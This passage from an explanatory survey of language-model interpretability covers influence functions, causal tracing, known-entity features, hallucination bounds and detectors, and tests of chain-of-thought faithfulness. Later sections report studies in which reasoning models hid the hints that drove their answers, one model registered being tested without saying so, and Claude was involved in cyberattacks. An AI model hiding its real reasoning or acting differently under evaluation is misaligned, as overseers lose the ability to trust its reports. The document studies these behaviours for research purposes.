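These models were small and got four-fifths of the facts wrong even with the full data. The trend in Chang and colleagues' results suggests that models that know more may depend more on direct statements.

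### When a method misses the source

Influence functions can also miss a source that exists. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which the right answer is certain. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts that it could not have learned anywhere else, such as a new function that always returns the same value.

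When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK, a method related to TrackStar, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's results fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

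Yu and colleagues traced the problem to individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The usual loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

$$\nabla L=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}},\qquad L_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. The tokens that state a fact therefore receive less weight the better the model has learned that fact.

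The remedy is to use the gradient of L_odds and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods, with TrackStar gaining the least. In a retraining test on an existing set of facts, deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the usual loss and by 40% when it used L_odds. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens made little difference in that test.

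TrackStar uses the usual loss and sums gradients over whole passages, so this problem probably explains part of why it performs poorly against keyword search on C4. How much it explains is unclear, because Yu and colleagues studied short additional training on invented facts with single-token answers.

### Evidence that only looks irrelevant

Some of the odd-looking results reflect real influence, so better scoring would not remove them all. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, showed this for grammar by retraining models. They ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on each of 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest and trained a new model from scratch.

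Removing the influential sentences for a pattern lowered accuracy on it by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Accuracy fell further for all 15 patterns and in each of five models. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, which the researchers could test for five of the patterns. The influential sentences were also specific to each pattern, since removing those for one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

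This is much stronger evidence than a single extra training step provides, but it applies to large groups of sentences and small models with about 67 million parameters. It also concerns grammar, which a model can learn from many related constructions.

Retraining does not always confirm influence scores, however. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the examples from instruction tuning, a later stage of training on instructions paired with answers. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted.

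Luo and colleagues then kept the instructions but rewrote the answers to teach the model either to decline or to answer. This had a much larger effect than rewriting random examples. The scores had therefore identified examples that mattered, but they did not reliably predict the effect of removing them, which is what influence functions are supposed to estimate.

### What the scores are good for

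*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that training data attribution should mainly be used to help developers choose better training data. Collecting more of whatever was influential before may not be enough, because a model that has already learned from a document may gain little from similar ones, and a document that had little effect early in training may become useful once the model knows more. A ranking of documents also applies only to the training run it came from, but if developers can work out what the influential documents have in common, they can test that property on new data.

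In a 2025 study of toxic language by Coalson and colleagues, removing the 10% of training documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Targeting small groups of toxic tokens instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level, with little harm to fluency.

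Developers can check a score by changing the data and training a small model, and they can discard a bad score without losing much. Someone whose income or reputation depends on the score is less able to do either.

### Paying and blaming data owners

Some researchers and companies want AI developers to pay authors and musicians according to how much their work influenced each output. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) describes such a market for music, in which a platform pays creators according to a noisy estimate of their contribution. Creators often cannot reproduce the estimate because they have no access to the model. Individual contributions also don't sum to the value of the group, since two musicians with similar styles are worth less to the platform together than two with different styles.

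Payments would also depend on who chooses the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Some used gradients, and others used a model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Rankings of the training documents agreed moderately between methods of the same type but little between methods of different types, and agreement varied by task. An author could therefore rank high under one method and low under another. Developers also have a financial interest in low scores, and *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found that payments to authors can fall even though the model keeps much of the value of their work.

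*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical writing assistant whose scheme for crediting and paying authors would avoid some of these problems. Everyone whose text the developer used would be publicly acknowledged and receive a share of a licence fee. Authors would get additional credit and a small payment when the assistant suggested something very similar to a rare creative element of their work. Sharing the licence fee requires a record of the training data but no influence scores. The additional payment depends on similarity, which an author can check by reading the two texts.

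A high influence score is not enough evidence to blame a document for a false answer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data and lead to "unwarranted blame". The professor's biography ranked first for the place where another man died, although it said nothing about that death, so blaming it would have made no sense if the model had named the wrong city. To hold a publisher responsible for a false answer, someone would have to show that its page makes the false claim and that the model would have answered differently without the page. Reading the page is enough to show the first, but showing the second requires retraining the model, which usually only the developer can do.

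Influence scores cannot show whether a developer was allowed to use a text. Matlin and colleagues write that a measured contribution "never confers permission to train on contested data". A score near zero is also not evidence that the developer left the text out, because the model may have learned the same thing from other copies.

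## What happens inside a model when it recalls or invents a fact?

An attribution map shows how the words of a question affect a model's output, but it doesn't show whether that output is true. When DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, LIME or SHAP would probably have scored "Kalai" and "birthday" highest, just as they would probably score "Einstein" and "birthday" highest for a correct answer about Einstein.

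A map might still provide a hint. If a model gives 15 June for every name it doesn't recognise, replacing "Adam Kalai" with another obscure name won't change the answer, while replacing "Einstein" will. But a name can also have little effect on a correct answer, such as when the rest of the question reveals the answer. To find out whether a model recalled a fact or made it up, researchers have to study the computation between the question and the answer.

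### The search for stored facts

A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention copies information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of the parameters, so researchers looked for facts there.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find out which vectors carry a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", the procedure has three steps:

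1. The model processes the prompt normally, and a program saves every vector.
2. The program adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and runs the model again. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. The program repeats the noisy run but puts back one saved vector, at token i in layer l.

The score of that vector is the amount by which it raises the probability of the right answer:

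$$\text{effect}_{i,l}=P_{\text{noisy, one vector restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps where the information travels. Over about 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in this example), recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks mattered much more than attention.

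Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when they process its last token. They then used this idea to edit facts. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in one of those networks as a memory that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value Wk, which represents what the model can state about it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME calculates a new value v* for the Eiffel Tower's key k* and changes the matrix to

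$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying this new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. Including the matrix C, which summarises the keys of other text, keeps the change to other facts small. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored.

If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layer with the strongest tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this in 2023 by editing the same facts in different layers, mostly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They found almost no relation between the tracing effect and how well an edit worked. Some layers were better for editing whichever fact was involved. The choice of layer explained nearly all the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results barely improved the prediction.

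Causal tracing may still be valid. It measures which vectors carry information while the model runs, and an edit can succeed without changing the source of that information. Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what another layer contributes. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

Two later studies, by Geva and colleagues (2023) and Nanda and colleagues (2023), traced in more detail how a model recalls a fact. They found that early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token and add information about the person or thing. Attention in later layers then copies the requested detail to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Nanda and colleagues also tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the early layers of a model with 2.8 billion parameters connect athletes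 to their sports. They narrowed this lookup down to a few layers but, despite a lot of work, could not explain how those layers do it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, are more optimistic about single neurons. They report that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the running vector at once, and that models implement facts in an interpretable but distributed way, so no single place holds a fact. They also compared open models before and after "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that no longer states a fact may still contain it.

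### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Causal tracing starts from facts that a model gets right, so it can't show what happens when there is nothing to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared names that a model knows with names it doesn't. They asked Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out all other names.

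The researchers then searched the model's vectors for a difference between known and unknown names. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, a_j(x) is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to make the sum accurate while using few features at once. As a result, a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

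For each feature, the researchers calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse. They wanted features that worked for all four kinds of name, so they ranked each feature by its worst result. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the best features appeared around layer 9. One was active on the known names "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Turquoise Submarine" and "Wilson Brown", a made-up player. The second also responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

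Both features could simply have been by-products of recall, so the researchers changed them and watched what the model did. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the vectors at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha\,d_j$$

The experiment used the chat version of the model and 100 questions about unknown names. Normally the model declined to answer some and invented answers to others. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. It declined slightly fewer than normal when the "known" feature was turned up, and invented an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

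The value of α was large, about twice the length of the vector that the researchers were changing. A change that large shows that a feature can make the model decline, but not how often it does so in normal use. In a more informative test, they altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could write in the direction of the "unknown" feature. Refusals fell sharply, so the model must have been using that direction even when nothing was added to the vector.

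The features also affect recall. In the later layers, the attention that fetches details about a name was stronger for known names than for unknown ones. Turning up the "unknown" feature weakened this attention even for known names, and turning up the "known" feature strengthened it. These results don't explain why a model gives one false answer rather than another.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before chat training. The base model already distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names, and chat training seems to have repurposed that distinction. But the chat model could not report the distinction well. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

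### A default to decline

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They replaced its feed-forward networks with a substitute made of interpretable features, then traced which features raised or lowered each other's activity for a single prompt.

The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. No well-known athlete has this name, and the model apologised and declined to answer. The trace showed a group of "can't answer" features that pushed it towards the apology. Features that are active in any conversation with a user had switched these on, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. When they gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it answered "Pickleball".

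When the question was about Michael Jordan, features connected with him activated a group of "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

The same mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, these features were inactive and the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

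The researchers tested this explanation by turning groups of features up or down:

| Subject of the question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" features up | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Known answer" features down | Sometimes writes words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | "Unknown name" features up | Does not decline |
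| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | "Known answer" features up | Invents a paper |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | "Known answer" features down | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the explanation, but the third does not, because making Michael Jordan's name seem unfamiliar should have led the model to decline to answer. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

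The evidence comes from four names, and only the Karpathy answer was a hallucination that occurred without any interference. The researchers also chose examples where their method worked, and it gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The agreement with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 makes the general idea more credible, but these cases don't show what share of hallucinations arises this way.

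### Why training leads to guessing

These experiments don't explain why a model would produce "Pickleball" in the first place. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation that applies to any model that learns to imitate the distribution of its training text, whatever its internal design. Their earlier result, that the share of birthdays a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appear only once in its training data, is a special case of this argument.

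They start by comparing two tasks, writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Let V be the set of true statements, E the set of plausible false ones, and p̂(x) the probability that the model writes statement x. Anyone can turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as true if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Now test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. If it is wrong at a rate of err_judge, the model writes false statements at a rate of at least

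$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training data.

The proof starts by doubling the judge's error rate, which gives the share of true statements below the threshold plus the share of false statements above it. Each false statement above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model generates these statements at least as often as their share of E. A calibrated model generates statements below the threshold as often, in total, as they appear in the training data. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false ones. Adding the probabilities of false statements above and below the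 threshold gives the bound.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. With 364 false dates, the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the judge rejects them all. It is right about every false date and wrong about the true one, so its error rate is one half. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

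The bound for facts that appear only once follows from an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of a sample consists of things that occur once, then about 20% of new draws will be things the sample doesn't contain. For unpredictable facts such as birthdays, the model can only guess at those. The exact bound subtracts small corrections:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

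Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of examples, and E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. With a billion examples about birthdays and δ at zero, each correction is about half a percentage point, so if s is 20%, the error rate is at least 19%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an earlier version of the result, without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

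Rare facts are only one cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though there is only one. Anyone who can spell the word can count its Ds, but the model receives it as a few tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and gets it right. Models can also repeat mistakes in their training text.

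A model can avoid hallucination by always answering "I don't know", and the bound allows this because such a model is badly calibrated. Pretraining produces calibrated models because any simple rescaling of probabilities that improves the fit to the training text also lowers the training loss. Later training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

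### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring scale suggests that admitting ignorance may earn less than a passable answer with invented details. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

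They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60% sure should then decline, because answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few special tests for hallucination would have little influence alongside dozens of benchmarks that reward guessing.

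The argument about incentives is logical, but the paper doesn't test it by training models under both kinds of marking. Damani and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025, training models to state their confidence and rewarding them for accurate confidence as well as right answers. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The result supports the claim that rewards affect how models deal with uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scores.

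The statistical argument by Kalai and colleagues predicts that a base model will get many obscure birthdays wrong, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model when someone asks for one. In their feature experiments, the Anthropic researchers traced one wrong answer about Karpathy, but the trace can't predict how often the model gets authors wrong or explain why training left it with a mechanism that misfires. An engineer could find a better way to suppress the "known answer" features without changing the incentive to guess, and a fairer test could make a model decline more often without anyone learning which features changed.

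Both approaches suggest that a model is prone to error when a name is frequent in its training data but the particular fact asked about is rare. Recognising the name turns off the model's default to decline, even though it has little to recall. The Karpathy answer may be an example, but the researchers did not check how often his papers appear in Claude's training data.

### Detecting an invented answer

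Users can benefit from a warning even if nobody knows why the model went wrong. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a detector based on semantic entropy. It has the model answer the same question about ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so different wordings of one answer count as one. The detector then calculates

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\log P(c\mid x)$$

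where P(c | x) is the probability of meaning c for question x. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is zero. If four of ten answers give 3 July as a birthday, three give 15 June and three give 1 January, it is 1.09.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping.

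The method detects false answers only when they vary. If a model has learned a common misconception, it gives the same false answer every time, so the semantic entropy is zero. The method is also slow, because the model has to write many answers and an essay has to be split into separate claims first.

Probes avoid the extra answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's vectors as input while the model writes. Developers train it on statements they have labelled as true or false, and the simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one vector. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature that served as a basic probe for an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responded to sentences about undisclosed or unknown information, such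 as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

In 2025, Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long answers. A language model with web search checked the names, dates and citations in each answer and labelled the invented ones. With Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes can mark a doubtful name as soon as the model writes it. However, they don't detect every kind of false claim, and they need access to the model's internals.

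Even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings if hallucinations are rare. Suppose 5% of the names in an answer are invented, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 names, it flags 40 invented and 95 real ones, so about 30% of its warnings are correct.

Even when a probe correctly flags an answer as false, it leaves most of the error unexplained. If it flags a birthday, the model may have seen the date once and failed to learn it, or never seen it at all. The name may also have resembled a famous one. The probe doesn't provide the right date or identify a training document. It may not even detect the model's uncertainty, because a classifier trained on labelled examples will use any pattern that separates them, and the model might simply represent obscure names differently from famous ones. To show that the model uses the pattern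 a probe detects, researchers have to change that pattern inside the model and see whether the answer changes, as they did with the features for known and unknown names.

### Turning internal activity into words

Developers build a probe to answer one question, which they choose beforehand. Newer tools describe a model's vectors in words. *LatentQA* uses a second language model, called a decoder, to answer open-ended questions about a vector. Its developers had no reliable record of what real vectors mean, so they created a training set that pairs each vector with questions and approximate answers. The quality of these answers limits how well the decoder can perform.

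Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without labels. They use two copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector h into a text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the difference between the two vectors as small as possible:

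$$\min\;\bigl\lVert h-\text{rebuild}(\text{describe}(h))\bigr\rVert^2$$

According to Anthropic, a description of a vector cannot be checked directly, because nobody knows what the vector really encodes. But if the vector can be accurately reconstructed from the description, the description must contain much of the vector's information.

In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the conversation only implied it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they showed that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without writing this anywhere. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods.

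They needed the confirmation because nothing in the training rewards a description for being true. Suppose a vector represents a basketball player, and the description names a team that isn't encoded in the vector. If the second copy ignores the team, the reconstruction is just as good, so training doesn't remove the false detail. The tool could therefore invent facts about a vector much as a model invents a birthday. A researcher using it to tell recalled dates from invented ones would first have to test it on cases where the right answer is clear, such as names that don't exist.

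The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a much shorter readout. It lists concepts that a model represents in its middle layers before it writes anything. Researchers measure how small changes to the vectors in a layer affect later computation, then average these effects over many positions in text to get a single matrix for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the vectors into clusters and largely discarded those that gave poor readouts, which made the lens show the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present this work as preliminary. A list of concepts still doesn't show how the model used them.

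These tools reflect a change in researchers' goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had long tried to explain models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months.

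Lindsey gives two main reasons. Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know why. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Translating internal activity into words has proved more practical than fully explaining the mechanism, and Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools on deployed models. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

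## Are a model's own explanations true, and do they help readers?

The easiest way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. The reply is in plain language, can cover a long answer in a few sentences, and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, internals or training data. The user can also ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a map of highlighted words. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of hypertension and explains that the patient's blood pressure is still normal, but that they have high cholesterol and a family history of the condition. A doctor can use this explanation far more easily than a table of Shapley values.

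A model's explanation of its own answer is hard to check because the model generates it in the same way as the answer, and nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached the answer. Training texts contain many examples of people giving reasons, so a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

Some self-explanations come after the answer, too late to have affected it. Others come before it, as a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps that become part of its input. These steps can influence the answer but don't have to. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

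As with attribution scores, researchers have to test explanations indirectly. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. A researcher can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. The researcher can also show the explanation to someone and see whether it helps them predict the model's decisions on similar applications. A third test is to plant a reason in advance, such as a note that the bank manager wants to reject the application, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

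### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted hint in 2023. They gave models hard reasoning questions with a cue, such as example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

Two years later, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with and without one of six kinds of hint. If a hint changed the model's answer to the one it pointed to, the chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought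 that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was not the reason. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often to earn rewards, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests this is likely because the new hints were more explicit, the new definition of an acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed between the tests.

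The definition matters a lot, as two ways of scoring the same chains of thought show:

| Hint in the prompt | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword rules and three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
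| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the hint is a professor's opinion, the models look either evasive or almost perfectly open, depending on the check. The first check used keyword rules that accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", and three other models judged only the chains of thought in which the rules found nothing. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor and then appears to work out the answer independently passes the first check but may fail the second. The second check is closer to what a reader needs to know.

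Some chains of thought may also have omitted the hint because it didn't influence the answer. Each model answered each question only once without a hint and once with each hint, so an answer could change by chance. In a sixth version of the test, Young only reordered the options to put a particular wrong answer first, and about 3% of answers switched to it. If a similar share of answers switches by chance alone, chance could account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row.

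Models may also mention some influences more often than others. Cornish and Rogers found that, on a set of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes how a model can give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For instance, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether the Moon is wider than Pluto and when asked whether Pluto is wider than the Moon. On ordinary questions, reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

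### What the final answer leaves out

A user may see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model in the same experiment followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

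The models differed widely. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The search included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. The prompt also asked the models to select an option, not to explain their choice, so a model that left out the hint wasn't necessarily concealing it. Young suspects that the difference is a side effect of training, since if only the final answer is rewarded, nothing encourages a model to mention there what influenced its choice.

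### Changing the prompt

Results from tests with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary use. In 2026, Hase and Potts found that a training method improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. Their program, CHIVE, has a model answer each prompt 30 times, and a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out anything unexpected. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

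In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function, randomNum, that took two numbers named "max" and "min". The model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the numbers "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A faithful explanation of the error would have to mention the names, which evidently caused it.

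Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on planted hints. But on new cases, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the Qwen models' behaviour about as well as they did, although it had no special training and saw only the conversation.

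Another experiment tested more directly whether models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about their own behaviour and on data about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so there was no sign of such information. Tools that read a model's internal activity, including one that translates it into words, did not help an outside model make these predictions.

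Training the Qwen models to write full explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but they misled strong ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the most favourable evidence for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted hints will become less useful as a test because better models are harder to mislead. They instead tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

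The researchers used seven datasets of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. A model made a decision about one person and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision about another person from the same dataset, whose profile differed in at most two details. They did this with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

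$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 possible errors, a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models in the study helped. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

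Much of the remaining error came from the explanations or the predictors, not from randomness in the models. Qwen3-32B's explanations had a gain of 35.6%, but a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%.

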